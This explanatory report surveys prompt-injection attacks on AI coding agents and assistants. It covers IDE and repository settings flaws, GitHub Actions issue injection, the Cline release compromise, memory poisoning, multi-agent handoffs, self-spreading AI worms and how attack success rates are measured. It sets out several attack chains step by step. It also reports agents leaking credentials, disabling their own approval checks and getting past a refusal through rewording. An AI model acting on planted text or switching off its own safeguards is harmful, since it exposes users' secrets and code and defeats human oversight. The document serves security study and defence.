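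Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers had a patch the next day. The repaired version is 1.3 according to Abu and 1.3.9 according to the official record, which lists no known use by attackers. Abu's post recommends monitoring agents while they run, and Aim sells a product that does this.

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 flaws that he had found over six months. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. The flaws affected AI coding tools including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers. Marzouk told The Hacker News that some of the attacks worked on "each and every AI IDE tested".

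These attacks combine planted text, an agent that can act without asking, and a normal feature of the editor. In one attack, the agent changes the setting that tells the editor where to find a helper program, such as a PHP checker, so that it points to the attacker's program. The editor then runs that program as part of its usual work. Another attack steals data without running any code. The agent reads a private file, then writes a JSON file that refers to a format description on the attacker's website. When the editor tries to fetch the description, it sends the private data with the request.

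The attacks that change settings work only if the agent can write files without approval. The Hacker News reports that this was the default for files inside the project folder. Marzouk argues that the makers of these editors left the editor itself out of their threat models because its features had been there for years and seemed safe. This explanation seems right, since a setting that only the developer could change was fairly safe. Anthropic addressed these problems in Claude Code by adding a security warning.

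The agent can also turn off the checks on its own actions. In one Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, planted text led the agent to change a setting so that all later commands ran without confirmation. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves.

### Settings that run when the project opens

An attacker can bypass the model by putting dangerous settings in the repository. Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder so that a team can share one configuration, but anyone who can change the project can change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found there.

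The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to format code after an edit. The researchers added a hook that opened Calculator whenever a session began. When they started Claude Code in the project, it displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, with a note that it might execute files "with your permission". They clicked to proceed, expecting another prompt before any command ran, but Calculator opened at once.

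Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, but Check Point then found a way around it (CVE-2025-59536). A project can list MCP servers, each with a command that starts it, and the new dialog asked the developer about them. However, two other settings approve such servers in advance, and an attacker could put those settings in the repository too. The researchers' command ran as soon as they started Claude Code, and Calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog.

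The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to Anthropic's servers. A project setting could replace the address of those servers with the attacker's. Claude Code contacted the new address before the developer answered the trust question, and every request included the key.

A stolen key could affect the whole team, because developers who share a workspace on Anthropic's platform also share its stored files. The platform doesn't allow users to download uploaded files, so Check Point asked Claude to make a copy of one. The platform treated the copy as a file Claude had created and allowed the download.

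| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Clearer warning before opening an untrusted project |
| Pre-approved MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves |
| Replaced server address (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests before the user trusts the project |

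Check Point published the details in February 2026, after all three fixes were made. The fixes prevent anything from running before the developer agrees, but a malicious project's hooks can still run once the developer trusts it. People who have just cloned a project to try it will often click yes, and few will have read its settings file first.

Codex had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-61260. At startup, it ran commands from a project's MCP settings without asking the user. As with the plugin flaw Plugin4Shell, a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have helped in any of these cases.

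### Setup that fetches the harmful part

A reviewer can find a dangerous settings file by opening it. In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products, demonstrated an attack in which the harmful command is not in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a small project that presents itself as a tool for publishing software. A developer clones it and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent then does the following:

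1. It reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the tool, which stops with an error. The error message says that the tool needs initialising and gives the command.
3. It runs that command, as a developer probably would.
4. The command starts a setup script, which looks up a text record for a domain name that the attacker controls. The domain name system mainly translates names into network addresses, but it can also store short texts.
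5. The script runs whatever text comes back.

In the demonstration, the text opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. The developer saw only two lines, one announcing the initialisation and the other reporting that the environment was ready. The attacker could replace the command at any time by editing the record, and the change would not appear in the repository's history.

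The harmful command is not in the repository, but the line that downloads text from the internet and runs it is visible there. A scanner could flag that line, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say no scanner would ever catch this. Legitimate installers sometimes do similar things, so flagging every such line would raise false alarms, but a careful reviewer could well question this one.

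The trick would also work on a person who follows the instructions without reading the script. An agent makes it easier because it treats the error as a problem to solve and goes straight to the suggested command. Tenet's fake error reports exploited the same behavior. 0DIN, which sells a scanner for AI systems, ran a single demonstration, gave no success rate and reported no answer from Anthropic. Still, it sensibly recommends that an agent show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything they download.

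### What a review of 78 studies adds

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) reviews 78 studies of attacks on coding agents and sorts the attacks by how the planted text arrives, what form it takes, and whether it acts once, stays, or spreads. Its main conclusion is that filters that look for malicious text are not enough, because attackers who know about a filter can adapt to it. In one study it cites, attacks adapted to six detection systems got through 78% to 93% of the time, although the systems' makers had reported rates below 12%.

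The review also rates the vulnerability of five coding tools, with Claude Code low, Gemini CLI medium, Copilot and Codex high, and Cursor critical. The ratings rest largely on features such as mandatory confirmation and sandboxing, and Maloyan and Namiot did not repeat any of the tests. Claude Code's low rating fits the later experiments, in which it was more resistant than Codex. But the rating is weak evidence of safety against flaws like those Check Point found, which bypassed the confirmation step.

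The review's numbers need checking against the original studies. It gives two counts of attack techniques, 42 and 31, and two of defences, 18 and 12. It also reports that data theft was the most successful kind of attack in *Your AI, My Shell*, at 84%. In the original, data theft had the lowest average success rate of the 11 categories, 55.6%, and included only nine of the 314 tasks. The 84% was the highest success rate for all tasks combined.

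### Why a sandbox doesn't settle it

In a typical sandbox, a command can change files only in the project folder and can contact few or no outside addresses. If the limits hold, a planted command that looks for passwords elsewhere on the machine finds nothing, and one that tries to send data out can't connect. These limits would have weakened many of the attacks in the 2025 tests, in which the agent created user accounts or changed how the machine checks logins.

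But the developer needs the files the agent writes, so those files have to leave the sandbox or be open to programs outside it. Liu and colleagues tested this weakness by telling the agent to put the harmful command into the project's main program file. The file contained harmful code in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). A developer who later runs the program outside the sandbox also runs the attacker's command, and no approval prompt appears, because running one's own program is routine. The tests measured only what the agent wrote, and a developer who reads the changes first might notice the command.

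A settings file may cause code to run even if the developer runs nothing. The editor often works outside the sandbox but reads its settings from the project folder, where the agent is allowed to write. Maloyan and Namiot recommend that agents ask before running commands but only log changes to project files. CurXecute and the IDEsaster attacks needed only a change to a project file. A safer rule would protect any file that another program will run or read instructions from, including settings, hooks, test files and build scripts. Which files these are depends on the editor and its extensions, and in many projects the agent has to edit some of them to do its job.

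If the boundary covers only the commands that the model requests, it may not cover those that the agent's own program starts while opening a project. Claude Code started commands this way in Check Point's tests. Developers can put the editor, the agent and the project in the same virtual machine, which protects the rest of the computer but not any passwords they keep inside the virtual machine.

Network limits need similar care, because a sandbox that blocked web traffic but still answered name lookups would have let 0DIN's script fetch its command. That command would have failed to connect to the attacker's server, but a different one could have changed a project file for the developer to run later.

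## What changes when an agent runs unattended in a build pipeline?

The attacks on developers' machines worked only after a developer opened a project or asked the agent for something. In a build pipeline, the agent can run without a developer doing either. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, starts a job whenever a chosen event happens in a project, such as a new pull request or a new issue (a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature). Developers first used these jobs mainly to test and release code. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that maintainers now also use them to have a language model label, summarise and answer the growing number of issues and pull requests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer a ready-made component that runs their coding agent inside such a job.

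An outsider can attack the job if anyone can open an issue, opening one starts the agent, and the agent holds a credential. Almost every public project accepts issues from any GitHub user. The agent nearly always holds a credential because the job needs a key for the model and usually a GitHub token, a secret code that lets it post its answer. So the main choices left to maintainers are who can start the agent and what its token can do.

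A planted issue, unlike Tenet's fake error, takes effect as soon as the attacker posts it, and the attacker can post another with different wording if the first fails. Nobody sees an approval prompt, so if the pipeline job allowed the agent to merge code, the forged code review that fooled Claude Code would not have needed a developer's click.

### Google's issue sorter

Aikido Security, the company Daelman works for, named this pattern PromptPwnd in December 2025. In this pattern, a build job copies the text of an issue, pull request or commit message into the prompt of an agent that has tools to change the project. An attacker's text therefore reaches the model in the same prompt as the maintainer's instructions, without even the label that marks a tool result.

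Google's repository for Gemini CLI had an automated job that asked Gemini to sort new issues. Gemini could run four commands, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. The job also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido tested an attack on a private copy of the repository with test versions of these credentials. Daelman wrote a bug report about a login button and added a passage, disguised as extra project instructions, that told the agent to replace the report's text with the credentials. The agent did so. Google fixed the job within four days.

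As a precaution, Google's job passed the issue's text as a separate value instead of pasting it into a command. This prevents an older attack that needs no AI, but it doesn't protect a model that has to read the issue. In *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, Owen (2026) reports that Radware found someone had posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Those commands run only where a job pastes the text into command-line code, and Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases.

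Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. However, it confirmed a working attack on only some of the jobs it found, and outsiders could not start every job. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's components run only for people who can change the project's code. Maintainers can turn this restriction off, and have reason to if they want help with issues filed by strangers. Daelman found that once it is off for Claude Code, an attacker can almost always obtain a powerful GitHub token. With Codex, the attacker also needs a second unsafe setting to be enabled.

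### A private file in a public comment

GitHub began previewing its own product of this kind, Agentic Workflows, in February 2026. A maintainer describes a job in ordinary language, and an agent running on Claude, Copilot or another model carries it out. In July, Noma Security published an attack on it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a job that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

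Noma's researchers staged this attack in their own repositories. They posted an issue that appeared to come from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of the public repository's README, followed by a request for the same file in a private repository. The agent fetched both files and published their contents in a public comment.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model at first refused a request for the private file, but complied when the request began with the word "Additionally". According to Noma, the word made the request look like part of a task already under way. The researchers found this wording by trying one variation after another, which an attacker could also do.

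MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) examined the files Noma had published and found that the job's description listed only read access to the public repository. The leak was possible because Noma's researchers had created a separate token with a wider scope, which gave the job access to the private repository. Several developers objected that this was Noma's mistake and not a flaw in GitHub, whose documentation tells users to grant access to as few repositories as possible.

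The objection is fair. An organisation that uses Agentic Workflows is exposed to this leak only if it has given a publicly triggered job such a token. MCP Directory suspects that some have, because using one token for everything is convenient, but it gives no count. The demonstrated attack was also triggered by assigning an issue, which an outsider can't normally do. MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves, while Levi says an automation did. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

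The demonstration exposed a gap in GitHub's safeguards. The token was read-only, so the agent couldn't have changed the private repository. The agent also couldn't post directly, so it proposed a comment that a separate job posted. These controls limited which repositories the agent could read and which actions it could take, but nothing checked where the comment's text had come from. Another step, which scans the agent's output for threats, let the comment through.

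Noma notified GitHub before publishing and suggested adding a note to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that GitHub had not added the note and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

### Agents that review code

Some pipelines use agents to look for security flaws in pull requests. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack on these agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

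Guan began with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which put a pull request's title into the model's prompt. He used the title to tell Claude to run a harmless command and report the output as a security problem, and the tool published the output in a comment. The same method exposed the Anthropic key and the GitHub token. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked one command, which lists running programs, and added warnings to the documentation.

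Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key after the researchers added a fake section of trusted content to an issue. Google paid them $1,337, according to Techzine. GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions* says GitHub filtered the secrets available to the agent, scanned for leaked ones and restricted network access. Guan got past all three protections, but the attack requires a person to assign the issue to Copilot without noticing the instructions, which GitHub's page doesn't display. GitHub also paid a bounty, but none of the three companies published an advisory.

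*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub Actions does not by default expose secrets to pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' own copies of a project. A stranger can therefore steal secrets through a pull request only if the maintainers have chosen a set-up that exposes them.

### From an issue to the whole repository

Those cases leaked keys, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed how a GitHub issue could give an outsider control of the code. RyotaK, of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, studied Anthropic's general component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions.

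The component checked whether the account that started it could change the project's code, but it accepted any account belonging to a GitHub App, a program registered to act on GitHub. Anyone can register an app, and any app can open issues on a public project. RyotaK's issue imitated an error message from the tool that fetches issues, with a suggested way to retry. Claude followed the suggestion, read the job's secrets from a system file and wrote them into the issue.

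Those secrets included the credentials that a job uses to prove its identity. An attacker could exchange them with Anthropic's server for a token that can change the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar job in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component and reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

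RyotaK also found that Anthropic's official example of an issue-sorting job let anyone start the agent, and that many projects had inherited this setting. The documentation called the setting risky but acceptable for jobs that could only edit issues. RyotaK described how an attacker could turn even that limited power into full control:

1. The attacker opens an issue that makes Claude reveal its limited token in the job's public summary.
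2. He waits for a trusted developer to mention Claude in another issue, which starts a job with more power.
3. He uses the stolen token to edit the developer's issue before Claude reads it.
4. Claude treats the altered text as the trusted developer's request and gives up the more powerful credentials.

Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, made the component ignore posts edited after the job starts, and removed secrets from the programs that Claude launches. It paid $3,800 and a further $1,000 for ways around its fixes. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting strangers start the agent.

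Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for security testing, had a similar experience. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that he learned from each Anthropic fix where to look next, and that his last method needed no connection to an outside server. He blames the program around the model, which may approve a command because the command only reads data, then publish the output by default. GitLost fits this explanation, since reading a file and posting a comment were both permitted. Meged found related faults at Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10. At OpenAI, one stage of a Codex job could leave files that the next stage trusted.

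### The Cline release

A real attack hit Cline, an open-source coding agent whose makers had announced 5 million installations. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone could start the job by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and Claude could run any command. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes the flaw.

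The job's GitHub token could not change code or publish releases, so an attacker needed a detour. GitHub Actions keeps a cache, a store of files that jobs save to avoid downloading them again, and the jobs on a project's main branch share it. Khan worked out this path:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper package.
2. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code inside the job.
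3. The code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, and GitHub deletes older entries to make room.
4. The code saves altered files under the names that the nightly release job will look for.
5. The release job loads those files, and the attacker's code copies the tokens for publishing Cline.

Before November 2025, when GitHub began deleting excess entries immediately, the third step could have taken up to a day. Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the code every time. The tokens for publishing the nightly test version could also publish the normal version.

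Cline's own account is Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered deleted posts from a public archive of GitHub activity. Together with Khan's timeline, they give this sequence:

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting job | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no reply, then or after three more attempts | Khan |
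| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a planted title in Cline's real repository | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the job within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen Cline tokens still work | Khan |
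| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 | Rizwan |

The attacker planted the issue 12 days before Khan's article came out, so they didn't learn of the flaw from the article. Bargury found that the issue's title copied Khan's test text, which had been visible in a public copy of the repository. The same account had probed a test repository of the software company New Relic a day before planting the issue, and Bargury concludes that the account probably belonged to a bug hunter making a demonstration.

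The planted issue and the unauthorised release are both well documented, but the link between them is partly inferred. The failed release jobs and the timing closely fit the attack path Khan described, and Bargury attributes the whole chain to one actor with high confidence. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

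The damage was small. Version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI differed from the previous release by one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. It was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The number of affected machines may be lower. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, partly because the package did not start OpenClaw's background service.

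Khan's warning that malware could reach millions of developers was about Cline's extension for code editors, which this release did not affect. Cline checked every version of the extension published during the period against its own records and found none that were unauthorized. But the tokens for publishing the extension were exposed to the same attack and remained valid until 9 February, so anyone who stole them could have sent those users an update before then.

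Cline admitted its response to Khan had been unacceptably slow. It removed the agent, stopped using the cache in release jobs and replaced its permanent npm token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. It also says any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. Those limits would have stopped this attack, but GitLost's agent had permission only to read and comment, and it still published a private file.

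## Can a planted instruction persist or spread?

An agent's context usually disappears when it finishes a task, so an attacker who wants to influence it again has to get it to read the planted text again. The text is much more useful to the attacker if the agent saves it and rereads it later, or passes it on to other agents. Researchers have shown both in tests. Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases are attempts by ordinary companies to plant text in an assistant's memory as advertising.

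### Notes that the agent keeps

A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers add a memory outside it. The program saves notes, such as the user's preferences, facts about colleagues or a summary of finished work. In later conversations, it puts all the notes, or the ones that seem relevant, into the agent's context. If the program saves a sentence from a stranger's email, that sentence can later appear as a plain fact next to notes the user dictated.

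*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text planted in a memory that the program loads every time from text in a mailbox or database, like the SalesBleed lead, that takes effect only if a search happens to find it.

OpenAI had already guarded against some of the danger. Once ChatGPT used a Connector, its link to a service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat. It also would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a Connector.

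In this version of ZombieAgent, the user shares a malicious file with ChatGPT once. The file makes ChatGPT save two rules. One tells it to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the email's instructions. The other tells it to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The addresses used to leak the data stay in the email, which is presumably why the ban on stored addresses didn't help. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers, even in new chats. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

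### How often does a poisoned memory take effect?

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested an attack that needs only an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

The researchers gave five memory systems a simulated office week, then planted one text in each of 16 scenarios and made the request that the text was meant to affect. Across four models, the agents saved the text about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. When they asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the texts worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or false facts.

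The 60% figure is a poor guide to how often such a text would matter in ordinary use, because the researchers always made the right request. In November, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *MemoryDojo*. They added planted text to a single tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation, so that the text could affect them only through the agent's memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later conversation in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model reworded the text to suit each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

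Most of the systems saved the original text nearly every time, so the differences arose later. Graphiti, which returns short facts about how people and things are related, retrieved the text in only 33% of later conversations, while A-MEM, which searches whole notes, retrieved it in 90%. Even then, the agent usually acted on the text no more than about a quarter of the time.

A poisoned memory can also reinforce itself. If the agent obeys the planted note, the program may save a record of that conversation too, and the next search finds two notes that support the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the instruction look like an established practice.

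Existing memories offer some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory, the attack worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never on the memory system Letta. But with another system, Memora, the agent still misbehaved at least once in 45% of runs. A long-time user's memory is probably harder to poison than a new user's, but it is still vulnerable.

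An obvious precaution is to check each note before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tried this on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer:

| What the attacker plants | Example | No defence | Consistency check before saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false note | The company's release server has moved to the attacker's address | 45.4% | 4.8% |
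| Several notes, each harmless alone | There are two servers; the new one is faster; its address is the attacker's | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| A note that matters only during a certain task | Copy the monthly financial report to an outside address | 76.7% | 27.8% |

Split notes are hard to catch with any check that looks at one note at a time, but the attack works only if the agent fetches all the pieces together. The example in the last row is easier to spot than the researchers suggest, because a note about sending financial reports to an outsider looks odd as soon as it arrives. Using a model to check each note before saving it cut that rate to 19.2%.

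### The "Summarize with AI" button

Microsoft (2026) found real attempts to poison AI assistants' memories. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found links to AI assistants containing 50 different prompts that tried to write advertising into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of which sold security products, and sat behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and similar links. A click opened the user's assistant with a prepared request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

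These were real businesses, and they could get ready-made code from tools that promised to help websites get cited by AI. The attack is cruder than planting an email because the user has to click, and the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its Copilot. It counted attempts, so the number of memories changed is unknown.

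### A ticket that recruits a second agent

Companies often run several agents that can hand work to each other. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how planted text can exploit these handoffs in Now Assist, ServiceNow's agent platform. Many companies use ServiceNow's software for their internal help desks.

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's researcher, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One reads incident tickets and sorts them. The other can read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then ran as follows:

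1. The ordinary user opens a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it can't do so itself.
2. The administrator has the sorting agent work on the ticket.
3. The sorting agent can't change records, so a background program called the Orchestrator looks for an agent that can, and finds the record agent.
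4. The record agent reads the confidential ticket and copies its contents into the user's ticket.
5. The user opens the ticket and reads them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The handover was possible because, by default, the standard models support it, ServiceNow groups agents in the same chat channel into one team, and it marks each agent as available to the others. AppOmni says many administrators don't know the Orchestrator exists.

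The chain can do more than its first agent for two reasons. It can use the tools of every agent on the team, so limiting the sorting agent's tools doesn't help if it can call another agent with more. It also has the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started them. ServiceNow's access rules would have refused the ordinary user who wrote the ticket, but they allowed the request because it ran with the administrator's rights. The attacker therefore gains the most when a user with broad permissions starts the agent that reads the ticket.

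In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. The attack works only if the tools run without human approval, and he reported no success rates. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends supervising powerful tools and putting agents with different duties on separate teams. It launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents the same month.

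### Text that copies itself

The ServiceNow ticket got one agent to use another, but it didn't copy itself. A worm has to make each victim pass on the malicious text. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one, called Morris II, that attacked email assistants that store incoming mail and look up related messages when they draft a reply.

The malicious email contained words to get past the model's restrictions, along with instructions to repeat the whole text in the reply and do something harmful, such as adding private details. An assistant that found the email while drafting a reply would copy it into the reply, and the recipient's assistant would then store it. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) describes another version, in which the instructions were hidden in an image that the assistant forwarded.

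*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The team used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over 20 successive copies, the text kept working almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were laboratory tests on models that are now old.

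ZombieAgent had a simpler way to spread. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same malicious message to each address. Radware (2026) called this "worm-like". But the agent never copied the message itself, so shutting down the attacker's server would have stopped the spread.

Brodt and colleagues argue that the name "prompt injection" now understates these attacks. They propose "promptware", or malware made of prompts, and divide an attack into seven stages: getting the text into the model's input, bypassing the model's restrictions, exploring the agent's surroundings, persisting, receiving new commands, spreading, and causing damage. A defender who can't reliably keep the text out can still try to block a later stage.

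They applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The increase is weaker evidence of a growing threat than these counts suggest, because the team chose prominent cases and most were demonstrations. The numbers largely reflect researchers building more elaborate attacks. All three cases they class as AI worms, including Morris II, are demonstrations.

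*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough newer test, an attack on OpenClaw agents in an isolated test network. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the altered Cline release installed, and it can take part in group chats with other agents. An infected agent persuades a newcomer to add "setup steps" to the file of standing instructions that the newcomer loads at the start of every session. Those steps run the attacker's command and tell the agent to pass them on whenever someone writes in the chat.

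The worm infected an agent, executed and was passed on in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, and the researchers didn't test any Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The worm had up to three attempts of eight turns each to persuade an agent. The most successful method, at 82%, was recommending a malicious skill instead of sending the text directly. Text became vaguer each time an agent retold it, so chains that relied on retelling were shorter.

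Once the instructions were in the file, no agent removed them over five restarts. Some agents refused to run the attacker's command but still passed the instructions on, so filtering commands alone would not have stopped the worm. OpenClaw's own sandbox did stop it, but the researchers found no public configuration with the necessary controls switched on.

### When does it keep going?

Each compromised agent must, on average, plant the text where more than one other agent will read and obey it. Zhang and colleagues write this as

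R = k × p

where k is the number of other agents one compromised agent reaches, and p is the chance that each of them becomes infected and passes the text on. If R is above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. The number of contacts needed is therefore 1/p:

| Test | p | Contacts needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm, Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 1.2 |
| AgentWorm, Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
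| Morris II, one set-up | about 20% per message | about 5 messages |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol, attack close to the user's task | 13.7% | 7.3 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed unrelated attack | 0.8% | 125 |

The AgentDojo figures, from *On Task, Off Track*, measure only whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction, not whether it passed the instruction on, so the real thresholds would be higher. A worm would have difficulty spreading among agents that fall for one attempt in 125, but it might spread among agents that fall for one in seven if they write to many other agents.

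Persistence helps a planted instruction spread because it gives the agent more time to reach others before someone removes the instruction, which raises k, the number it reaches. An instruction that lasts for one conversation can spread only during that conversation, but one in a startup file can still spread weeks later, when the agent makes a new contact.

Zhang and colleagues projected what would happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each reached five others per round and owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% ended up infected. The projection assumed the figure of five, and also that every agent ran the same model and was equally likely to contact any other. In practice, an agent also sends messages to people who have no agent, and these don't count towards the five.

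None of these studies reports a self-copying instruction spreading among real users' agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), also using an isolated network, tested a worm that doesn't need another agent to obey planted text because it uses its own model to break into machines.

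## How often do the attacks succeed against current models?

Published estimates of how often agents act on planted text differ widely, even for a single model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, *On Task, Off Track* found a rate of 0.8% or 13.7%, depending on the kind of attack. OpenAI measured 3.77% in its own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The security vendor PromptArmor measured 33.3% in its *FrontierBreach* test.

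All four figures can be right, because each team chose its own attacks, set-up and definition of success.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *pikit*, a toolkit for such tests from the Chinese company Tencent, define it as

ASR = N_FULL / N_valid × 100%

N_FULL is the number of runs in which the attack achieved its whole aim, and N_valid is the number of runs that finished without a technical fault. A run does not count towards N_FULL if the agent only quotes the planted text, or if it calls the tool the attacker intended but with different inputs.

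The choice of attacks usually affects the measured success rate more than the formula used to calculate it. The toolkit can combine 13 ways of wording an attack with 16 kinds of carrier, such as a calendar entry or a log file, each in two forms, for a total of 416 combinations. Earlier tests on similar coding agents had found that most of these never worked, so Ying and colleagues tested only the nine that did best in screening. They measured a 6.0% success rate on a coding agent whose model they don't name. Averaging over all 416 would almost certainly have given a much lower rate, even though the agent was the same.

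Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Model makers can train against the fixed attacks in older benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) showed that good scores against fixed attacks can mean little. Its adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose makers had reported attack success rates of 0%, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

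### Fifty attempts at 2%

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and the attacker tries 50 times. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

So a rate that sounds low for one email gives a patient attacker better than even odds.

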